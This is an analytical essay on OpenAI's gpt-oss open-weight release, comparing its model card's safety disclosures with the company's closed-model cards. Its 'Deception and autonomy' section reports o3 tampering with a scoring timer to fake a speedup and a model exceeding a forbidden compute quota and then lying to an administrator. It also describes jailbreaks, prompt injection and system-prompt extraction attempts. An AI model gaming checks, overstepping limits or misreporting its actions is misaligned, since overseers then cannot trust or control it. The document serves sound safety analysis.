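# The gpt-oss model card: how OpenAI documented the risks of releasing open weights

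## The release of August 2025 and the documents that came with it

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI normally keeps its language models on its own servers and sells access to them, so it can watch for misuse, correct mistakes and block customers who break its rules. It cannot do any of these things with gpt-oss. Before the release it therefore had to estimate how dangerous someone could deliberately make the models, and most of the unusual material in its safety documents comes from that work.

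A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the output is good. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, using much less computation. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts, and an attacker might fine-tune it on examples of compliance with dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

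The gpt-oss models are open-weight rather than open-source. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Reuters, in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, distinguished such models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the source code, training data and methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

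Once people have copied a model's weights to their own machines, the developer cannot see what they ask it, turn it off or make them install a corrected version. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives only limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, notes that nobody can recall a released model and that fine-tuning or jailbreaking (using prompts that trick a model out of its refusals) can get around its safeguards.

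### The two models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the main safety document, gives 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and 20.9 billion for the smaller, so the numbers in the models' names are approximate. Both models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks four of them for each token, the fragment of a word that a model handles at one step. The larger model therefore uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs little computation for its size.

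| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | 80 GB, on one GPU | 16 GB |

OpenAI also compressed the weights. It stored the experts' weights, which make up more than nine tenths of the total, at 4.25 bits each. The larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes at the more usual sixteen bits per weight. Compression lets it fit on a single data-centre graphics processor, and lets the smaller model fit in the memory of a decent laptop. Hardware is therefore not much of an obstacle to someone who wants to run either model for misuse.

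Both models read and write text only. OpenAI trained them to search the web and run Python code, and a user can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute them, including for profit. OpenAI's separate *USAGE POLICY* for the smaller model is two sentences long, and its only requirement is to "comply with all applicable law". OpenAI does not serve the models itself, and its help page directs people to their own infrastructure or to hosting companies.

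In August 2025 the larger model came close to o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model that OpenAI had released that spring. It scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, against 81.4% for o4-mini, and 62.4% against 68.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. OpenAI wrote in the card that the model "approaches" o4-mini, but in its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it claimed "near-parity" and said the model did better than o4-mini on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. In the card's own comparison, however, the model scored slightly lower than o4-mini on both years of that test, with 96.6% against 98.7% for 2024 and 97.9% against 99.5% for 2025.

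Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

Before August 2025, OpenAI had last published the weights of a language model in 2019, with GPT-2. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company was unsure whether people would use it for things like phishing emails. It released the model in stages, smallest version first, and published the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. It did this partly to make money, as it said openly, and partly because it could narrow or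 withdraw access if an application turned out to be harmful. It continued to publish the weights of some other kinds of models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had had great success with open models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about them (Fortune, 2025). About two months later, he announced a plan for a new open-weight model.

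OpenAI had already set out how a developer should test such a model. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public about the risks and benefits of widely available weights, and NTIA (2024) counted more than 300 replies. OpenAI's reply, dated 27 March, says that the company and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations (OpenAI, 2024). If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

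The company drew two conclusions about open weights from this. The first was that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning, because a developer who tests only the model as released learns little about what a hostile user could turn it into. Sixteen months later, OpenAI quoted this passage in the gpt-oss card as the principle behind its tests. The comment does not specify an attacker's budget, skill or data, so what counts as "reasonable" depends heavily on what the tester assumes about them.

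OpenAI also concluded that a developer of open models may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, meaning protections outside the model such as monitors on conversations, because a user who holds the weights can often remove them. In 2024 the company thought this mattered little in practice, since it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky. If a later model posed severe risks, it wrote, protection might have to come from measures in the wider world, such as early access for the defenders of critical infrastructure or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It did not propose any safeguard inside the model that would make a dangerous open model safe to publish.

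### The Preparedness Framework and the High level

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is dangerous in this sense. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and applied to gpt-oss. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms, such as a toxic answer or a leaked phone number, by other means.

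The framework has three tracked categories, the areas in which OpenAI measures every major model, and in each of them a threshold named High. In general terms a model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The specific definitions are these:

- Biological and chemical: the model gives a "novice", somebody with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only in so far as it goes beyond what the person could have done with the tools of 2021.
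- Cybersecurity: the model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
- AI self-improvement: the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

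The level above High is Critical, for capabilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat. No OpenAI model had reached it in 2025. The first was Astra, which reached it in cybersecurity, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

The procedure begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level in question. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or probing by experts. It considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores, so the scores alone do not settle its judgment. The SAG advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees that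 decision.

Under the framework, testers should try to draw out as much capability as the expected attacker could, which includes fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For malicious users, the framework lists three things that OpenAI might be able to show: that the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights gives up both monitoring and control of access, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals. If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have had almost no safeguards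 to offer, so the case for release had to rest on the finding that the model stayed below the threshold even after hostile modification.

That finding would have been easier to take for granted a few months earlier. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT agent, a closed product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*). It was the first product the company had rated that way (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the step precautionary, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Because the product was closed, OpenAI could turn on extra safeguards and see how they worked while it was still unsure of the risk. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, which it published nineteen days later.

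### The four documents

The model card, dated 5 August 2025, is the central document. It describes how OpenAI built the models, how they behave by default, and how an adversarially fine-tuned version of the larger one scored on the framework's tests. OpenAI usually calls its reports on closed products "system cards" because they cover the product controls as well as the model. It chose "model card" for gpt-oss on the grounds that other people would build systems around the models and decide how to keep those systems safe. The card also records the SAG's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training methods.

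Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the evidence for that conclusion in more detail in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a research paper from the same month. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattack, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High, and with open models from other developers. They leave the final verdict on risk to the framework's wider process. Their numbers do not exactly match the card's because they used a near-final version of the model, while the card covers the released one. The phrase "worst case" in the title is also stronger than any single experiment can support under the framework, which treats such results as a lower bound.

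*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, with a different ending to its abstract. In August 2025 the researchers wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version they wrote that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This claim about harm needs more evidence than the earlier statement about the company's decision, since harm depends on who uses a model and for what, as well as on its test scores.

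The 5 August announcement is addressed to developers and mostly covers performance, cost and where to get the models. Its short passage on safety summarises the fine-tuning experiment and refers readers to the card and the paper for details. OpenAI also used the announcement to open a contest, with a $500,000 prize fund, for people who found new safety problems in the models. The contest was one way for OpenAI to keep learning about models it could no longer observe.

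The last document came eleven weeks later, from outside OpenAI. Before the release, OpenAI had shown its fine-tuning method to three reviewers, namely METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. On 23 October, METR (2025) published a statement listing its recommendations and how far OpenAI had followed them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit the statement to OpenAI for approval. It examined the method for estimating what a malicious fine-tuner could achieve, but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

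## What the card discloses and omits beside OpenAI's closed-model cards

OpenAI published three safety reports on closed products within four months of the gpt-oss release, so readers can check what it did differently when it released the weights. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) covers two reasoning models sold through ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. The card for ChatGPT agent followed in July, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) came out two days after gpt-oss. The four reports share several tests and have similar headings, which makes the gaps easy to spot.

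| | gpt-oss | o3 and o4-mini | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 August 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Name of the report | Model card | System card | System card | System card |
| Rating in biology | Below High | Below High | High, as a precaution | High, as a precaution |
| Parameter counts and architecture | Detailed | None | None | None |
| Computing time for training | 2.1 million H100-hours | None | None | None |
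| Training data | Subjects and rough scale | Broad types of source | No description | Broad types of source |
| Tests for deception | None | Yes, by an outside evaluator | None | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Tests with malicious instructions in web pages | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Controls around the model | Advice to developers | Monitors and human review | Monitors, bans and user confirmations | Safeguards for High capability |

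### Model card or system card

OpenAI called the report a "model card" because other people would control the systems around gpt-oss. The name seems to be more than a relabelling, since a similar safety score has different consequences in this report than in the closed-model cards.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI collected difficult biology prompts from red teamers, people whose job is to make a system misbehave. The model on its own responded safely to 87.9% of them. OpenAI explained that its other safeguards, such as a second model that reads the conversation and can block an answer, have to catch the remaining failures. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model gave safe answers in 69.2% of a set of hard conversations about non-violent crime, slightly better than o4-mini's 65.8%. But o4-mini runs on OpenAI's servers with the company's monitors in place, while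 an unsafe answer from gpt-oss reaches the user unless someone else has added a monitor.

Some of the responsibility for safeguards therefore moves to developers. OpenAI writes that they will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections around its own products. It also tells them not to show users the models' reasoning text without filtering or summarising it. In April, OpenAI had summarised the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini itself and had tested the summariser, which scored 95% on OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests. The advice to developers is not binding, and one who puts gpt-oss into a product with no safeguards does not break the usage policy.

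Releasing the weights causes this shift, whatever the card is titled. The card reports no test of a sample system, such as gpt-oss behind a simple monitor, though OpenAI could still have run one and published the scores as a guide for developers.

### Architecture, computing time and training data

OpenAI has been secretive about the design of its closed models for years, and the three system cards do not give even a parameter count. For gpt-oss, it published the numbers of layers, experts and parameters, the compression method, and many other details. For example, the layers alternate between attending to a window of 128 nearby tokens and attending to the whole context of up to 131,072 tokens.

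Anyone who downloads the weights can count the layers and experts, so OpenAI gave up little by printing those numbers. It conceded more by disclosing the amount of computing used in training, which the weights file does not contain. The larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia processors on which many AI companies trained their models at the time, and the smaller model took almost ten times less. The larger model's total is equivalent to about 240 years on a single H100, or about nine days on ten thousand. OpenAI gives the figure under the heading of pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The figure may therefore leave out the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

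OpenAI also documented harmony, the message format it trained the models on. Each message has a role, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the system message first, then the developer, the user, its own earlier messages and finally tool outputs. The model writes its reasoning, tool calls and answer on separate channels. OpenAI can handle this formatting itself on its own servers, but every developer using gpt-oss has to get it right, and OpenAI warns that the models perform at their best only if they do.

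OpenAI describes the training data as a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" that focuses on science, technology, coding and general knowledge and has a cutoff of June 2024. It says it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biology, with filters it had made for GPT-4o. It does not report how much text the filters removed or how much dangerous material got past them.

The gpt-oss card says less about where its data came from than the o3 and GPT-5 cards do. Those two list public internet data, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. They also mention efforts to remove personal information. The gpt-oss card omits both the list and the mention of personal information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's index of how transparent AI developers are, quotes the sentence from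 the o3 card and still gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

The card also omits the training recipe. OpenAI used reinforcement learning techniques "similar" to those for o3, on problems from "coding, math, science, and more". It does not disclose how it rewarded good answers, what share of the problems came from each subject, or how long this stage lasted. Outsiders can run and modify gpt-oss, but they could not reproduce it from the card.

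### Deception and autonomy

The most serious gap in the gpt-oss card is in its coverage of how the models behave when they work on their own. OpenAI designed them for agentic use, in which they take many steps towards a goal with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. OpenAI's April card shows what can go wrong with such a model, largely because outsiders tested for these problems.

METR, which later reviewed the fine-tuning method for gpt-oss, spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, and o4-mini tasks of about an hour and a quarter. o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. One task was to make code run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments on that task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring program instead, for instance by altering the timer so that the code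 seemed to take almost no time.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested the same two models for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals the developer or user does not share. In one scenario, a model had 100 credits of computing time, which was too few for an urgent job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, falsely reported that it had stayed within the limit. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms if nobody monitors the models. Because Apollo gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to follow it, the scenario is evidence of what they can do under pressure, but only weak evidence of how often they would do it in normal use.

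To address this problem in GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks made impossible by broken tools or missing files and rewarded it for admitting failure. It then compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on four tests. The share of deceptive responses fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5 on coding tasks with an obstacle, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. The improvement was smaller on the fourth test, where the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer rose from 44% to 53%.

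OpenAI reports nothing comparable for gpt-oss. The omission matters more because OpenAI trained the models with methods similar to o3's, and two days after releasing them it published a card describing o3's false claims about its own actions as a known problem. OpenAI was well placed to measure whether gpt-oss has the same problem, and how badly. The gpt-oss card also does not mention the kind of training in admitting failure that GPT-5 received.

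In OpenAI's defence, deception is not among the three tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework. The ChatGPT agent card has no section on it either, although outside testers from SecureBio noticed that agent passing off the output of its own substitute scripts as results from a real biology tool. Open weights also let any researcher run the missing tests without asking OpenAI for access, but only after the release, when OpenAI can no longer withhold the model because of what they find.

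METR's role had also changed since April. For gpt-oss, it commented on a method, based on a draft paper, some unpublished details and a one-hour meeting with the researchers. SecureBio tested the model directly in biology, but the card records no outside test of autonomy or hacking.

### Smaller gaps, and some additions

The ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 cards include tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model will read. ChatGPT agent ignored the planted instructions in 95% of one set of cases with its visual browser. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse and to rank the output of tools below every other message, but did not publish a test of that ranking. The gpt-oss card's "prompt injection hijacking" test puts the attack in the user's own message, so a developer can learn little from it about attacks that come from websites.

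The gpt-oss card reports how well the models handle user messages that conflict with the system message or the developer message, but it also omits a score for developer messages that conflict with the system message. Companies that host gpt-oss for others would most want to know about this last conflict, because they can set rules in the system message while their customers, the developers, write lower-ranking messages. When OpenAI tested this conflict in April, o4-mini followed the system message only 68% of the time.

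The gpt-oss card also leaves out some routine measurements that the April card includes. The April card scores overrefusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also tests models against jailbreaks written by human red teamers and checks whether a model gives different answers to people with typically male and female names. The gpt-oss card also lacks the explanation of confidence intervals that OpenAI gave in April and July, so readers have less help judging whether a difference of two or three points is meaningful.

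In other places, the card goes further than the closed-model cards. OpenAI wrote a new biology test for it, based on unpublished laboratory procedures, and expanded its simulated network attacks from two scenarios to five. The card also reports adversarial fine-tuning, which the o3 and ChatGPT agent cards do not.

Comparing scores between the cards is risky even where the tests have the same name. PersonQA is a set of questions about public facts on individuals. In April OpenAI reported that o4-mini hallucinated, or made up an answer, on 48% of them, but the figure in the gpt-oss card in August was 36.1%. The larger gpt-oss model scored 49.1%, so it looks about as reliable as o4-mini by the April figure and clearly worse by the August one. OpenAI had warned that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and "may vary slightly", and it worded the measure a little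 differently in the two cards. Either could explain some of the gap, but twelve points is more than a slight variation, and OpenAI doesn't comment on it in the gpt-oss card. Scores on the hacking exercises are also hard to compare, because between April and July OpenAI replaced many of the exercises with harder ones, on which models score roughly 30 to 50% lower.

### Two models, one adversarial test

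Most of the everyday safety tables cover both sizes of gpt-oss and report how often each model produces disallowed content, can be jailbroken, follows the instruction hierarchy, hallucinates or relies on stereotypes. The adversarial fine-tuning covers only gpt-oss-120b. The card does not explain why, but OpenAI probably reasoned that if the larger model stays below High after adversarial training, the smaller one should too.

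That assumption is sensible for biology, because biological tests depend heavily on knowledge and the smaller model has much less of it. The smaller model correctly answered 6.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 16.8% for the larger model. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, almost nine points below the larger model.

The two gpt-oss models are nearly level in programming, a skill close to hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7%, within two points of gpt-oss-120b. It was slightly ahead on the 2025 AIME math problems, scoring 98.7% with tools. Hostile training probably wouldn't lift the smaller model past the larger one by enough to matter, but the card has no result that rules it out. An attacker who wants the most capable model would choose the larger one, so OpenAI tested the right model for a worst case. But it left open how much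 a poorly equipped attacker could get out of the smaller one, which more people can afford to retrain because it fits on a laptop.

### The commitment to test fine-tuned models

OpenAI once promised to do this kind of testing for closed models as well. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it committed to evaluating versions of its models that were fine-tuned for the relevant kind of misuse and had no safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says the company did not keep this commitment and then removed it.

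The two texts confirm his account of the promise and its removal. Version 2 keeps fine-tuning only for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. For other models, it calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, using the best available software for getting results from it. The document's rationale is that testers should have the same access as a real attacker, and someone who can reach a model only through ChatGPT cannot retrain it. The argument is reasonable for that kind of attacker, but it does not cover someone who steals the weights, and it is weak for any closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune.

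It is harder to tell from these cards whether OpenAI broke its 2023 promise, while it was in force, to test models tailored to the misuse, because the o3 and o4-mini card was the first to appear under version 2. The cards do show the practice that replaced it. For o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested helpful-only models, which it had trained to comply with unsafe requests. Neither card describes a version with extra training in biology or hacking, which can add to the knowledge that removing refusals reveals.

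According to the gpt-oss card, OpenAI showed its outside reviewers benchmark results from "a maliciously fine-tuned version of OpenAI o4-mini", so it had run such a test on at least one closed model by the summer of 2025. The results are not in o4-mini's own card, though OpenAI does not date the experiment and may have run it after publishing that card. OpenAI has published the finding for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, the closed model that gpt-oss most resembles.

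### Revisions to the card

OpenAI changed the gpt-oss card after publishing it. A copy from launch day and a later one are both dated 5 August 2025, and neither lists a change log in its table of contents. The later version adds a list of contributors and some references. It also corrects "Griffin" to "Gryphon", the name of a biosecurity company that helped write some of the tests, and renames one simulated hacking target from "Spareshub" to "Online Retailer".

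The later version adds that OpenAI used jailbreak prompts on the rival models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 to get round their refusals in a biology test. Readers of the launch-day copy could not tell whether those models' scores reflected a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer. The added sentence also appears in OpenAI's web version, under the heading "Published August 5, 2025", as if it had been there from the start. The changes are small, mostly improve the document and leave its conclusions the same, but a citation that identifies the card by its date could refer to either text.

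By 2026 OpenAI was recording changes to its closed models more clearly. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August of that year, it issued a separate card and distinguished the two versions by release month. The dates on its website are less dependable. Its web copy of the o3 and o4-mini card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the original PDF. On the same page, OpenAI states that the system is no longer in production and refers readers to the current card, but it cannot retire gpt-oss in that way.

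## Safeguards in the weights and safeguards left to others

OpenAI put three safeguards into gpt-oss itself. It filtered dangerous material out of the training text, trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and trained them to prioritize some people's instructions over others'. Everyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards, at least until somebody alters the model. OpenAI also protects its own products with monitoring, account bans and emergency fixes, but these depend on its servers, so people who download the weights don't get them.

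### Filtering the training text

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filter, which targets harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half, but the card's description of the training data mentions only the filter.

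The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way, to find out whether the cut had made gpt-oss worse at biology. The two models get similar scores on general tests such as GPQA and AIME, so if the missing text mattered much, o4-mini should have done better on biology tests. The researchers first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, with the same data they had used on gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the result. o4-mini did no better, and gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

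This was not a controlled test, because the two models differ in more than their biology data, and OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, design or computing time. For example, if gpt-oss is the larger model, its size could have made up for the missing text. The comparison also provides little evidence about the GPT-4o filter. The halving is the only difference in data that the researchers describe, and if o4-mini's training text went through the same filter, the comparison could not detect the filter's effect.

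The finding is partly reassuring. Wallace and colleagues point out that if gpt-oss lost little capability when OpenAI halved the biology text, an attacker may gain little by training it on more of the same. But they also warn, in their list of limitations, that restoring the documents the filter removed might add capability beyond what their own fine-tuning achieved. These statements are compatible because the first is about general biology text, which OpenAI reduced, and the second is about the hazardous text that the filter removed.

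*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, found that filtering can work much better than this. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same design but different filters. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. In a harder version, where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they performed as well as the unfiltered model on subjects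 outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by later training, whose safeguards earlier studies had consistently broken within several hundred steps.

The results most likely differ because the teams removed different amounts of text. A fact that appears in many documents will usually survive the removal of half a dataset. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything near the topic, including a good deal of harmless biology. Scale may matter too, because gpt-oss-120b has about seventeen times as many parameters as their models and was trained on trillions of tokens, compared with 550 billion, so it may learn facts from fewer mentions. The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues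 tested recall of facts, while OpenAI's biology tests include finding the error in a laboratory procedure, which depends partly on reasoning that a model can learn from other subjects.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed both results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Several of them had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not neutral, but their conclusion is modest. They think filtering can prevent a model from acquiring technical capabilities, but its effectiveness may depend heavily on the details. They also say precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

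Even a very good filter can leave a model able to use dangerous information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI trained it to search the web, so it could do the same with dangerous text it finds there. O'Brien and colleagues note that the added danger may be small in such cases, because a person could read the same page without a model. This is less reassuring when the page is hard to find or understand.

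### Training the models to refuse

OpenAI's main method for teaching refusals is deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model learns the company's safety policies and reasons about how to apply them. OpenAI used it to train gpt-oss to refuse requests for things like criminal advice and to resist jailbreaks.

On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, the larger model responded safely at least 96.7% of the time in every category, and the smaller one at least 94.7%. Both were generally within one or two points of o4-mini. These scores reveal little, because OpenAI's recent models all do so well on the set that it no longer separates them, and the company planned to stop publishing it. The newer Production Benchmarks are more useful. They consist of long conversations that resemble real use but are deliberately difficult, and another language model grades the responses. Some of the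 results, as percentages of safe responses, were these:

| Type of conversation | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 57.3 |
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 63.3 |
| Harassment and threats | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| Extremism | 93.2 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Intent to self-harm | 95.0 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 84.9 |

The larger model did better than o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories, tied with it on extremism, and did worse on violent crime. In the card's text, OpenAI mentions only the smaller model as falling short on violent crime, but the card's table shows that both did, the smaller by ten points and the larger by almost three. OpenAI does not report how many conversations each category contains, so the larger model's deficit could be chance, though the smaller model's is less likely to be.

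On the whole, OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss is about as safe by default as o4-mini holds up, but that standard is not very high. In the hard conversations about violent crime, the unmodified larger model gave an unsafe response almost one time in five. Most users will never have such a conversation, but people who want help with a violent crime will, and with open weights they can try as many times as they like.

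OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks by taking requests from its standard set and inserting tricks already known to work on language models. gpt-oss-120b responded safely to between 97.9% and 99.3% of them, depending on the subject, and o4-mini to between 97.4% and 99.1%. The smaller gpt-oss model was up to two percentage points behind o4-mini on three of the four subjects and level on the other. These scores are good but cover only known tricks. Someone with the weights can try new ones indefinitely without being noticed, and can also interfere with the model's internal calculations while it runs, which a ChatGPT user cannot do.

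### Whose instructions come first

The third safeguard is the ranking of messages in the harmony format, with the system message first, then the developer's and then the user's. It is mainly for businesses that build on gpt-oss. OpenAI collected examples in which these messages conflict and trained the models to follow the higher-ranking one.

gpt-oss is clearly worse at this than o4-mini. In the tests below, the user tries to make the model break a rule in the system message, and the figures are the percentages of attempts that the model resisted.

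| The user tries to get the model to... | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system message | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Say a forbidden phrase | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Reveal a password | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |

Suppose a furniture shop runs its customer service on gpt-oss-20b, with a system message telling the model to approve a refund only if the customer gives a valid return number. This is much like the "access granted" test. If customers' tricks worked as often as OpenAI's test prompts, about 361 of every 1,000 attempts to get an undeserved refund would succeed, compared with 220 for gpt-oss-120b and 83 for o4-mini. If each attempt were independent, a customer who tried three times would succeed at least once 74% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, 53% against gpt-oss-120b and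 23% against o4-mini. Real attempts are not independent, since some tricks fail however often people repeat them, so these figures are rough. Still, the shop should have ordinary software check the return number instead of leaving that decision to the model, and it should assume that customers can read its system message.

OpenAI writes that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini, and that more research is needed to explain this weakness. It adds that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the attacks they encounter. This is an advantage of open weights, although a small company is unlikely to have the staff to do it.

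The ranking of instructions protects whoever runs the model from the people who use it. It does not protect the public from whoever runs the model, because that person writes the system message, which ranks highest. If a criminal downloads gpt-oss and runs it, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

### The protections that stay on OpenAI's servers

The ChatGPT agent card shows what OpenAI does when it controls the product. Because OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology, it built several layers of protection against people seeking help with biological weapons, in addition to the model's own training.

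A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology. It passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user sees the response. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of the biology-related content. On examples chosen to be difficult, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and roughly a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content. Automated systems and human experts also look for users who are trying to make a weapon. OpenAI can ban these users, try to stop them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

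| Protection around ChatGPT agent | What happens to it when someone downloads gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | They remain until someone trains them away |
| Monitors on all traffic | They are gone unless the operator installs its own |
| Human review, bans and police reports | They are gone, because OpenAI has no accounts to review |
| Quick fixes for new jailbreaks | OpenAI can publish a better model but cannot replace existing copies |
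| Fewer restrictions for vetted researchers only | Everyone gets the same weights without vetting |
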